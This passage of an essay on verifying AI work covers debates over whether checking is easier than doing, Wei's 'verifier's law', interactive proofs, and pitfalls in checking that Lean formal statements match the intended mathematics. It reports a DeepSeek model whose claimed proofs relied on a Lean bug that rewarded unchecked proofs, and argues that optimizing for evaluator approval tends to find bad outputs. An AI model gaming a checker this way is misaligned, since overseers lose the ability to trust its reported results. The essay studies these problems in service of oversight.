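Leike's most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that once had two committees review the same papers. By his estimate, a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review (four reviews of three hours each), yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike calls this "incredibly high", but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (1/16 of the time to accept and 9/16 to reject). Reviewers can also agree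 and be wrong, because they can share a blind spot. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. And the NeurIPS reviewers are specialists, so the experiment can't show that outsiders could do the same job.

Leike admits several exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is one's signature. Consumers can't assess nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and the market is full of bad ones. If evaluators aren't allowed to run a piece of code because of what it might do, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

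Wentworth thinks supplements are the more typical case. In the 2024 essay, he considers his keyboard, carpet, water bottle and refrigerator, and expects that researching any one of them would usually reveal defects that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. The claim is testable, as Wentworth agrees, but he hasn't tested it because, he says, investigating many different products would be very costly. One commenter reported the opposite experience, that looking into popular products mostly revealed clever features they hadn't noticed.

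Other readers thought that Wentworth had changed the subject, because Christiano claims that checking is *easier* than making, and Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is *easy*. A water bottle may have hidden faults, but its owner can tell that it doesn't leak, even without being able to make one. A commenter called Mark added that Christiano doesn't believe verification is generally easy, and thinks it is hard to tell whether somebody is good at their job.

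This distinction removes much of the disagreement. Suppose a bridge takes 1,000 hours to design and an independent engineer can check the design in 100. Checking takes a tenth of the work, but a layperson still can't do it without engineering expertise.

Some disagreement remains about what happens when a single property is hard to check. Wentworth argues that if people's survival depends on a system having a property that nobody can verify, it doesn't help that everything else is easy to verify. Mark replies that a property like "does not deceive its users" covers many different behaviors, that people can test for some of them, and that each test provides some evidence. Whether partial evidence is enough depends on how much damage a missed failure would do, and for a product like a water bottle it is enough.

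In the 2022 discussion of Leike's proposal, Wentworth and Christiano also debated which fields are easy to evaluate. Both gave mathematics, physics and computer science as examples. Wentworth argued that evaluation is easy in these fields because they have developed exact formulations of their central concepts, and that even in physics it is not easy where no such formulation exists. Christiano replied that recognizing a good formulation is easier than inventing one.

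Wentworth then offered a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, the vast majority of those that look like good proposals to an evaluator are bad, because being good is a further, complicated condition. So a search for documents that look good will almost always find a bad one. Christiano objected that the argument applies equally to proposals written by humans, and that its conclusion stays the same however skilled the evaluator is, until the evaluator is practically perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was a crux. On the first point, he said that human authors can observe their own thinking, so they have more than the finished document to go on.

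Christiano's objection seems to refute the argument as a general claim. People who try to write good papers don't pick at random from all the papers that would impress a referee. The argument is stronger when the solver aims only for the referee's approval.

### Verifier's law

Some AI training comes close to creating such a solver. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned high scores. A quick, reliable check is therefore useful for scoring attempts during training, as well as for judging a finished solution. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He considers a task most verifiable if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the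 result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed.

One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. Google's AlphaEvolve tackles this type of problem by generating candidates, scoring them and building on the best. At the other extreme, anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. In between, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them.

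"Law" is a strong word for this, since Wei doesn't measure the proportionality. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, but he also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so this sample was bound to favor his claim. It is still very plausible as a rule of thumb, and Leike's later experience fits it. *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that his team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 working on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear measure of success, and didn't make much progress. The team did better in areas of alignment research where it had found a way to measure progress.

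Wei also observes that preparation can make a task easier to verify. An answer key makes a math competition trivial to mark, and thorough tests make a program quick to check. As in the 8051 contest, the expertise goes into the preparation rather than the marking. Preparation can also leave gaps. A layperson can quickly check that a website like Instagram displays photos, but not that it stores passwords safely, so Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify that such a site works is only partly true.

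### Questioning a stronger prover

An evaluator who has no answer key can sometimes question the solver instead. Computer scientists call this an *interactive proof*. A *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier*, who can do only quick computations but can make random choices.

Take two networks of six numbered dots. In one, the lines form a single ring through all six dots, and in the other they form two separate triangles. Both have six lines, and every dot has two neighbors. The prover claims that the networks are really different, meaning that no renumbering of the dots turns one into the other. They then repeat the following round:

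1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks.
2. The verifier renumbers its dots at random and sends the prover the resulting list of lines.
3. The prover names the network it came from.
4. The verifier compares this answer with the coin.

If the list is 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5, 5–2, the first three lines form a triangle, so the prover correctly answers "triangles". Because the networks differ, a capable prover will be right every time.

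Now suppose the claim is false, and both networks are rings with different numbering. After the random renumbering, every possible list is equally likely to have come from either network, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right is 1/2 in one round and 1/2ᵏ in all *k* rounds. A false claim survives 10 rounds with probability 1/1024 and 20 rounds with probability about one in a million. The prover's intelligence doesn't affect these probabilities, as long as the coin stays secret.

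Anyone can compare two networks of six dots without help. With thousands of dots, finding out whether two networks match could be very hard, but the verifier's job stays just as simple. *Computational Complexity*, a set of lecture notes from the Swiss university EPFL, gives this problem as an example of one that has an interactive proof but is not known to be in NP. According to the notes, a verifier who allowed no chance of accepting a false claim could check only problems in NP, so the extra power comes from tolerating a tiny risk of error.

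That power is considerable. Interactive proofs exist for every question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. This includes who would win many board games with perfect play, if the rules limit the number of moves. A machine that had worked out the answer could convince a verifier who had no hope of doing so. (Proposals to have AI systems debate each other before a human judge draw on this idea.)

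This method works only when the claim is formal. The verifier could test whether the networks were different because "different" had an exact meaning, and randomly renumbering the dots didn't change whether the networks met that definition. If the dots were villagers and the lines friendships, and somebody wanted to know whether two villages had a similar social life, the verifier would first have to decide what "similar" meant. Twenty rounds of the protocol would leave a one-in-a-million chance of error about whether the networks matched under some renumbering, but wouldn't help the verifier judge whether that was the right question.

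### Sorting a task

An evaluator can find out what kind of checking a task allows by asking four questions in order.

1. Do the people who want the problem solved agree on what counts as a solution? If they don't, they need to settle that first.
2. Can anyone compute or observe whether a solution meets the criterion? Computing requires a formal statement. Observing requires something that visibly happens or that an instrument can measure. Without either, the evaluator has to rely on argument and judgment.
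3. How soon does the result arrive? Until it does, any verdict is a forecast, and good forecasts usually take knowledge of the field.
4. Who can do the checking, and do they need training, equipment or access that the evaluator lacks?

The second question resembles a test in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, which expresses the most optimism about research that people can evaluate with experiments, formal methods or both.

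| Task | Agreed criterion? | Computed or observed? | How soon? | By whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam timetable | Yes, once the school lists its rules | Computed | Under a second | Anyone with the program |
| Refrigerator | Partly, and only the buyer's own | Observed | Minutes for size, years for reliability | The buyer, or a testing laboratory |
| New diet | Yes, once people choose which health effects count | Observed | Years | Researchers who can run a trial |
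| Software without security holes | Roughly | A hole is observable, its absence usually isn't | Possibly never | Specialists find holes, and anyone can watch an attack |
| Town bypass | No | Traffic is observable, overall success isn't | Months for traffic | Engineers for traffic, nobody for the whole |

Many tasks need more than one kind of check. A program can check the wages calculated by new payroll software against the tax tables, and the clerks will know within a week whether they can use the software, but neither check will reveal whether a thief could read the bank details.

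The questions should also be about the piece of work being judged. Wentworth imagines a company in which each of 100 workers makes one part of a product, and a mistake in any part ruins it. When the product fails at launch, everyone can see the failure at once, but the worker who made the backup yellow connector still doesn't know whether it was any good.

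## Checking that a formal statement in mathematics says what was meant

A mathematician who receives a Lean proof that compiles can read only the statement, because Lean has already checked the argument. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, considers this an excellent arrangement, because "checking a translation is dramatically cheaper than checking a proof." Miranda, an AI researcher, hopes people can use Lean to oversee AI systems whose arguments are too long for anyone to follow.

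Miranda's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, the easy case described earlier. Checking its formal statement step by step shows how much harder other statements can be to check.

### Find the headline statement

A Lean project can contain thousands of theorems, so the evaluator first has to find the one that is supposed to be the main result. The Lean community warns against relying on names, since anybody can call a complicated claim TheRiemannHypothesis even if it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. People also confuse stating a claim with proving it. A file that defines the claim "2 + 2 = 5" without proving it still compiles, because Lean allows false statements and rejects only invalid proofs.

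In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog where mathematicians write about Lean, counts 290 results with code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong about roughly one in eight of these results.

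### Read every definition it rests on

The same post gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks fine at first glance:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, so *a*, *b* and *c* can all be 0. If *n* = 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = 0³ + 0³ = 0 and *cⁿ* = 0, so the two sides are equal and the statement is false. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0 fixes it.

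Xena expects any mathematician who knows Lean to spot this. Someone who knows number theory but not Lean could easily miss it, because many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1. Someone who knows Lean but has never thought about Fermat's theorem might not realize that allowing zeros makes the statement false. So checking even this two-line statement takes two kinds of knowledge, although neither has to be very deep.

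Most statements in research mathematics use terms whose definitions depend on other definitions. The evaluator has to check these definitions until they reach ones that other people have already checked. For Lean users, those are usually in Mathlib, the shared mathematical library, whose maintainers review what goes into it. The maintainers have also checked Mathlib's statements of several famous problems, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, so an evaluator can use those without checking them from scratch.

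When Mathlib lacks the definitions a formal statement needs, a person checking it may have to follow a very long chain of definitions. The Hodge conjecture is a famous problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations. In November 2026, a proposed formal statement of it relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, not counting any proof of the conjecture.

The classification of finite simple groups is another difficult case. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification sorts them into several infinite families plus 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom has produced a machine-checked proof. The file containing the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed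 to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

Software can at least find the lines that affect what a formal statement means. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about Brownian motion (the random jiggling of small particles) that depends on 227 definitions and other items. A tool called Lean Compass picked out 14 for a person to read. The rest help to prove the theorem but don't affect its meaning.

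### Try small cases, including ones that should fail

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody writes the condition "*p* + *q* = *n*" as "(*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0". These are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic. But when Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at 0 because there are no negative natural numbers, so 2 − 3 is 0.

Now let *n* = 100 and *p* = *q* = 3. Both *p* and *q* are prime, and Lean evaluates (3 + 3) − 100 as 0, so the condition holds and 3 and 3 count as two primes that sum to 100. The same pair works for every even *n* from 6 up, and 2 and 2 work for *n* = 4. Lean will therefore certify a one-line proof of this misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture.

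*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists other traps besides subtraction, including division by zero, which gives 0 in Lean, and the square root of −1, which also gives 0 if the statement uses the square root for real numbers. These results don't make Lean inconsistent. A Lean function has to return something for every input, so the library's developers chose default values that are harmless as long as the person writing a statement remembers them.

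Testing small cases would expose both mistakes, but the two statements need different tests. An evaluator who tries zeros in the Fermat statement finds a counterexample. The Goldbach statement is true as written, so checking it for *n* = 4, 6 and 8 reveals nothing wrong. The evaluator can find the mistake by testing the condition with a wrong answer. If the condition holds for 3 and 3 when *n* = 100, the statement was formalized incorrectly.

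The Goldbach mistake is more dangerous than the Fermat one. Nobody can prove a false statement (unless Lean has a bug), so an AI that attempts the bad version of Fermat's theorem will fail or return the counterexample, and either result should make people recheck the statement. A statement that is too weak leads to a valid proof, which gives people little reason to be suspicious.

Sometimes the original problem is wrong, and small cases help there too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem which says that the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* satisfy

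*x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*

The values *x* = 1 and *y* = 4 satisfy the equation, since 1 + 16 − 1 = 16 = 4 × 1 × 4. They give *u* = 2, so the left side of the formula is 1 + 2√3, or about 4.46. But the powers of 2 + √3 are 1, about 3.73, about 13.93 and so on, and 4.46 isn't among them. The source had swapped *x* and *u*, so a faithful translation of the original problem would have reproduced the error. With the two in the right order, the left side is 2 + √3, which is the first power.

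### Prove known facts about the new definitions

When a definition is too abstract to check by plugging in numbers, the evaluator can ask for proofs of facts that should be true of it. An AI can write these proofs and Lean checks them too, but the evaluator has to know which facts to ask for.

Qiu and colleagues give an example from a project on statistical learning theory. The theorem concerned a sequence of random quantities, each with an average of zero given what was known beforehand, like a gambler's winnings from a series of fair bets. The Lean version accidentally required that the outcome of each bet be known before the gambler placed it. If the outcome is already known and the expected payment is zero, the bet pays exactly zero, so the Lean version covered only gamblers who never win or lose anything.

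A developer later found and fixed this error. An evaluator could have found it sooner by asking for a proof that an ordinary coin toss for a dollar satisfies the theorem's conditions. Anyone who understands the theorem's purpose would expect that proof to be easy, but the faulty definition made it impossible.

Proving the main theorem can test the definitions it uses. For the finite simple groups, Xena considers Axiom's proof to be by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group had mistakenly described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it.

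But this test can't detect a definition that is too broad. If a definition lets in groups that don't belong, every finite simple group is still on the list. To rule this out, the evaluator would need a second theorem, that everything on the list is a finite simple group and is the one its name suggests.

### Compare it with an independent version

If two people formalize the same sentence independently, they can ask for a proof that their versions are equivalent. If one version of Fermat's theorem allowed zeros and the other didn't, no such proof would exist, and they would discover the difference when the attempt to find one failed.

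A difference in wording doesn't by itself make a formal statement wrong. ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems with formal versions, includes an exercise about perfect sets, which are closed sets without isolated points. The first edition of ProofNet spelled out the definition because Mathlib didn't have one, and a later edition uses Mathlib's. A mathematician working on paper would treat the two as interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove that they agree. The proof is tedious, but it gives the evaluator real evidence.

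The comparison can't catch a mistake that both versions share. If two people had carefully translated the equation with the swapped *x* and *u*, their versions would have agreed. Two copies of the same AI model are also more likely than two people with different training to misread a sentence in the same way.

### Confirm what Lean compiled

The evaluator now knows what the statement on the screen means, but Lean may have checked a different one. Lean's notation is flexible enough that an author can redefine the natural numbers or the plus sign and then display something that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem. The comparator tool described earlier catches this because it also compares the definitions behind the solver's and the evaluator's statements. According to the tool's Reservoir page, the evaluator also gives it a list of permitted axioms.

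The axioms matter because Lean's "sorry" command lets authors postpone a proof, and Lean then treats the unproved claim as an axiom. Lean's editor puts a check mark beside a finished theorem even if it depends on an unfinished one, so the evaluator has to ask for the list of axioms to find out whether a proof is missing. The Lean manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, so they need to be checked with comparator too.

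Compiling the code can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's theorem, the author's own computer quickly ran out of memory. The author declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The evaluator still relies on Lean itself. Hales gives a reason to trust its logic. Lean uses a type theory, a kind of logic whose grammar rules out paradoxical objects such as "the set of all sets that are not members of themselves". Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner, which showed how to translate standard set theory into a logic of this kind, and one version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore be a contradiction in set theory with those axioms, which would be a more serious problem for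 mathematicians than a flaw in Lean.

Bugs in the software are a more realistic worry. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe one, since fixed, that let a Lean command report success even though the kernel had never checked the proof. At least three of the proofs that the AI company DeepSeek claimed for one of its models depended on this bug. Training had rewarded the model for whatever Lean seemed to accept, so it may have used the bug without intending to cheat.

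Even so, the statement is usually the weak point. A small AI-written website, Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, ran a similar set of checks on its own 26 Lean files in November 2026. Six kernels accepted every file, but AI agents that compared the files with the website's text found 13 sentences that claimed more than the files proved.

### How often the statement is wrong

The best evidence comes from benchmarks, which AI developers use to measure how well their systems prove theorems. A benchmark typically pairs each problem in ordinary language with a formal version, so auditors can compare the two.

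Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks in 13 published versions, with 10,318 problems in all. Their software looked for risky patterns. When it found a division, for example, it tried to prove that the divisor could never be zero, and reported the problem if it couldn't. It made 4,833 reports. In 398 cases it also proved that something was wrong, for example by finding numbers that disproved the supposed theorem.

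The audit shows that mistakes are common enough to worry about, but neither figure measures how common they are. Many of the 13 versions are copies of each other, so one mistake can count several times, and the software can flag a division that is safe for reasons it didn't detect. About half of the 398 certified faults also seem to come from a single benchmark in which many problems were written as axioms, which lets a system "prove" a problem by citing it. The figures also leave out statements that contain no risky patterns but are about the wrong thing, because the software can't detect them.

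It also shows, perhaps unintentionally, how hard it is to judge a statement. The paper's first example of a missing condition is an exercise about linear maps, which send vectors to vectors. The exercise takes a linear map *T* on a space *V* and asks for a space *U* inside *V* that meets two conditions. Applying *T* to *U* must give every vector that applying *T* to *V* gives, and zero must be the only vector in *U* that *T* sends to zero. The textbook says that *V* has finitely many dimensions, but the Lean version doesn't. The auditors call this condition essential for the result.

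Any basis for the vectors that *T* sends to zero can be extended to a basis for all of *V*, and the added vectors span a suitable *U*. This works in infinitely many dimensions too, if one accepts the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms. The Lean version is therefore true and more general than the textbook's, and anybody who proves it has also done the exercise. The auditors were right that the two versions differ, but they misjudged the effect of the difference.

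Mistakes in the formal statements also mislead people about how capable AI systems are. The auditors corrected 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written, and one AI prover then solved three of them and another solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, and the provers' scores on ProofNet fell after people repaired some of them. A benchmark can contain both kinds of mistake, so an evaluator can't tell from the score whether it is too high or too low.

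AI models can help find such mistakes, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems for which the auditors already knew the right answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors. Only 24% of its alarms were correct, so someone would have to check about three false alarms for every real error. The model was much better at finding missing conditions and wrong definitions than subtle mistranslations.

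Qiu and colleagues tested newer models on statements from real projects. They searched the development histories of 18 Lean projects for repairs, withdrawn theorems and similar signs of trouble, and collected 197 statements with the definitions needed to understand them. Of these, 110 did not match the mathematics they were supposed to express. That proportion is not an estimate of the error rate in Lean projects generally, because the researchers searched for likely errors. The most common fault, in 48 cases, was that the statement applied under the wrong conditions, like the version of Fermat's theorem that allowed zeros.

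The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 83% of the statements correctly. Calling every statement wrong would have scored 56%. The model missed about 19% of the faulty statements. A more elaborate prompt reduced this to about 7%, but 28% of the statements the model flagged were correct, and overall accuracy fell to 75%. Which prompt is better depends on whether missing an error is worse than wasting an hour of an expert's time.

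These results call for some caution because GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, proposed the reference answers, and a human stepped in only where Astra was unsure. If both models miss the same kind of error, the test won't reveal it.

Some correct verdicts also came with bad reasons. In one case GPT-6.1 Sol rightly rejected a statement but claimed that a certain kind of finite number system always allows subtraction. The system with only 0 and 1, in which 1 + 1 = 1, is of that kind but doesn't allow subtraction, because nothing added to 1 gives 0. This same fault made the statement wrong. Although the verdict was right, an evaluator who relied on the explanation to repair the statement would have left the fault in place.

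Human experts still catch some of the worst failures. In the spring of 2026, researchers at Meta used AI to translate large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, a project Hales includes among the year's milestones. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who were more critical. One of them, Jack McCarthy, examined a book in which the project reported having formalized 56% of the statements it aimed for, and he could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. The translations had compiled, and other AI systems had checked most of them for faithfulness.

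### Is it really cheaper?

Miranda's claim holds up well as a comparison. Reading two lines about Fermat's theorem is less work than reading 13 million. For the finite simple groups, the 5,600 lines of definitions are about 2% of the code that the statement's file draws on.

Reading the definitions is less work, but it is still a lot. At one minute a line, which is optimistic for unfamiliar mathematics, the definitions behind the classification would take 93 hours to read, and those behind the Hodge conjecture over four working weeks. A reader would also have to keep many of them in mind at once. And the reading shouldn't be rushed, because, as Miranda admits, a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all.

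The effort needed to check a formal statement depends largely on who does it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to later check with confidence that AI had formalized his research papers correctly. He had little programming experience and thinks he was probably the worst student in the class. This is one person's account, and nobody tested how many errors he would have caught, but it suggests that mathematicians can learn to read Lean with little effort.

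However, Taylor was checking his own papers, so he already knew what every theorem was supposed to say. Learning that had taken him much longer than ten hours. Lean removes the need to follow the proofs, but a programmer fluent in Lean and new to his field would still have to learn the mathematics to know what the theorems are about. An outsider would have to learn both Lean and the mathematics.

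One way to reduce the reading is to guide the definitions and statements oneself, as Taylor sometimes does, and leave the rest to the AI. This is probably easier than working out what the AI's own definitions and statements mean. Experts can also share the work by adding the missing definitions to Mathlib and checking them once, so that nobody who works on the Hodge conjecture afterward has to read the 10,000 lines again.

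This works only if somebody does the checking. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalization but worry about calls to do it as fast as possible. They think rushing would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources. A wrong definition in a widely used library would be an example of such damage. It would change the meaning of every later theorem that uses it, though the proofs would still be valid because Lean checks every step.

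Reading statements seems likely to become a larger share of the human work. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took people around 20 work-years. Anthropic's far longer proof of Fermat's theorem took 11 days. AI has made formal proofs much faster to produce, but people's ability to read definitions hasn't improved nearly as quickly.

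Miranda expects that most of what people care about, even love, could be expressed formally. That may be possible in principle, but checking that the formal version says what was meant would be very hard. Tests of mathematical statements depend on facts that nobody disputes, such as that 3 and 3 don't add up to 100, but it is much less clear which facts a definition of love would have to satisfy.

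### The written proof and the Lean proof

Bastounis and colleagues discuss a different mismatch. AI companies often publish a proof in ordinary language together with a Lean version. Lean may not have checked the ordinary-language proof, though readers naturally assume it has.

The paper distinguishes two tasks that people call autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language by AI. In the first, someone has already translated the theorem's statement correctly, and the AI only has to produce any proof that Lean accepts, using the written proof as a guide. In the second, the AI has to translate the whole text faithfully, including every definition and every step of the argument. Compiling is enough to show that the AI has done the first task, but not the second.

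One of their examples is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong because at *x* = 0 the original expression is 1 and the factored one is −1. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which has no negative factors in that range. ChatGPT used the correct one without pointing out the error, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and has a valid formal proof, but the written proof is still wrong.

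Their main example is OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Whether this is the version of the problem that people cared about is a separate matter. One step in the written proof solves an equation for an unknown function in terms of a given function *F*. The proof states that if *F* and its first *m* + 4 derivatives are under control, then so are the unknown function and its first *m* derivatives. The corresponding Lean theorems require control of the first *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*.

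The difference comes from how each argument adds up an infinite series. Both break the functions into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k*, where a larger |*k*| means a faster wave. Taking *m* derivatives of the unknown function multiplies the size of each wave by up to about |*k*|ᵐ, and solving the equation can cost another factor of |*k*|. Controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* divides the size by about |*k*|ᵐ⁺⁴. What remains is

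|*k*|ᵐ⁺¹ / |*k*|ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/|*k*|³

In two dimensions, the sum over all *k* is finite whenever the power is greater than 2, so 3 is enough. The Lean argument uses one more derivative than necessary and gets 1/|*k*|⁴.

So Lean checked a slightly weaker result than the one in the paper. This didn't affect the theorem, because the function *F* has derivatives of every order and the weaker result was enough for the Lean proof. The researchers found another step where the Lean proof uses a different bound and a different method, and they suspect there are more. They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error, only that the Lean code doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

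This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its intermediate results needs a referee to check it, as with any other proof.

The paper also makes the more ambitious claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". Its argument starts with a textbook that defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an *n* exists.

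Suppose the equation is *x* + *y* − *n* = 0. It has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0 for every *n*, so no *n* lacks a solution and *r* doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation gives *n* = 0 and *r* = 1. Lean then confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1, which is true, although the textbook's definition gives *r* no value.

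A translator that never makes this mistake has to determine whether *n* exists. Checking one candidate *n* means showing that none of the infinitely many combinations of values for the other unknowns solves the equation, which in general is as hard as deciding whether a program ever halts, and there are infinitely many candidates. Bastounis and colleagues prove that for equations with nine or more unknowns besides *n*, no algorithm can always give the right answer, even with an oracle for the halting problem. The task gets harder without limit as the definitions get more complicated.

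The theorem is correct, but it limits everyday translation less than the slogan suggests. It shows that no single method can give a correct answer for every possible equation. A translator can still settle particular cases, such as *x* + *y* − *n* = 0, which took one line. A translator may also say "I don't know", or write "if there is such an *n*, then …", which keeps the assumption visible without deciding whether it holds. Human translators have no general method either, yet mathematicians understand each other's definitions reasonably well.

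The theorem also does not weaken what Lean guarantees. If the formal statement says what was meant, a correctly checked proof establishes the result, however badly the accompanying paper explains it. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, and say that OpenAI's Lean code shows that the company's Navier–Stokes theorem is correct.

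## Proofs that meet the stated problem but not the intended one

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is true and matches one of the options in the official prize problem, but many mathematicians who study fluids were dissatisfied because they had wanted a different theorem. Their complaint concerns one term in the equations, not the differences between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code.

### The four alternatives

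The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each point and time, *p* is the pressure, and *ν* is the viscosity, or internal friction. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. On the right, *ν*Δ*u* evens out differences in velocity, −∇*p* pushes fluid from high pressure toward low pressure, and *f* is an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The second equation means fluid can't pile up or thin out anywhere.

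In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven problems. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks for a proof of any one of these statements:

- A: In infinite space with *f* = 0, every smooth starting flow has a solution that stays smooth forever.
- B: The same holds for flows that repeat periodically in every direction.
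- C: In infinite space, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no solution stays smooth forever.
- D: The same holds for flows and forces that repeat periodically.

"Smooth" means having derivatives of every order. In infinite space, solutions must also have bounded energy, and the starting flow and the force must die away quickly at large distances.

A and C look like opposites, but they aren't. The opposite of A is that some smooth flow breaks down *without* a force, whereas C allows one. That leaves three possibilities:

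| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| No flow breaks down, with or without a smooth force | True | False |
| Some flow breaks down with a smooth force, but none without | True | True |
| Some flow breaks down without a force | False | True |

In the last row C is true because *f* = 0 is itself a smooth force.

A much simpler equation shows how both statements could be true. Suppose a particle at position *x* on a line moves at speed *x*⁴ sin²(π*x*) + *f*. With *f* = 0, the speed is zero at every whole number, so a particle that starts between 2 and 3 can approach 3 but never pass it. No particle ever escapes to infinity. Now let *f* = 1 and start the particle at 0. It always moves at a speed of at least 1, so it reaches 1 within a second. After that, crossing from *n* to *n* + 1 takes less than 1/*n*² seconds, because the particle is extremely fast except near the whole numbers. The total time for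 the whole infinite line is less than

1 + (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 1 + π²/6

or about 2.64 seconds. A constant force of 1 is as smooth as a force can be, and it makes an equation break down that never does so by itself.

The table also shows that at least one of A and C must be true, because if A is false, some unforced flow breaks down, which makes C true. If someone entered "A or C" into Lean as the formal statement of the prize problem, this argument would prove it in a few lines, without any fluid dynamics. Fefferman's wording avoids this because a solver has to prove one particular alternative.

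### How OpenAI proved breakdown with a force

OpenAI published its proof of C and D on September 8, 2026. In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets up a vortex that spins faster as it contracts toward a point. When a time *τ* remains before the breakdown, the core of the vortex has a radius of roughly √*τ* and a speed of roughly 1/√*τ*. Its height shrinks at nearly the same rate as its radius, so its volume is roughly *τ*^(3/2). Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, which gives

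*τ*^(3/2) × 1/*τ* = √*τ*

As the remaining time falls by a factor of a million, the speed rises and the energy of the core falls, each by a factor of about a thousand. (The true exponents differ slightly from the ones these figures imply.) The speed can therefore grow without limit while the energy stays finite.

The difficult part was keeping the force smooth. For any flow, one can calculate the force that would produce it by putting the flow into the equation and seeing what is left over. If *f* could be any force, proving C would be trivial, because one could choose a flow that becomes infinitely fast and calculate the *f* that produces it. That force would normally become infinite too, which the smoothness requirement rules out.

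On its own, OpenAI's vortex would also need an infinite force in a ring around the core. The proof adds wavelike pulses there. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, and the fluid's motion amplifies the pulse. Together the pulses cancel the infinite part of the force, and what remains is smooth. If allowing a force is a loophole, it is a narrow one, because Fefferman's problem statement already ruled out infinite forces.

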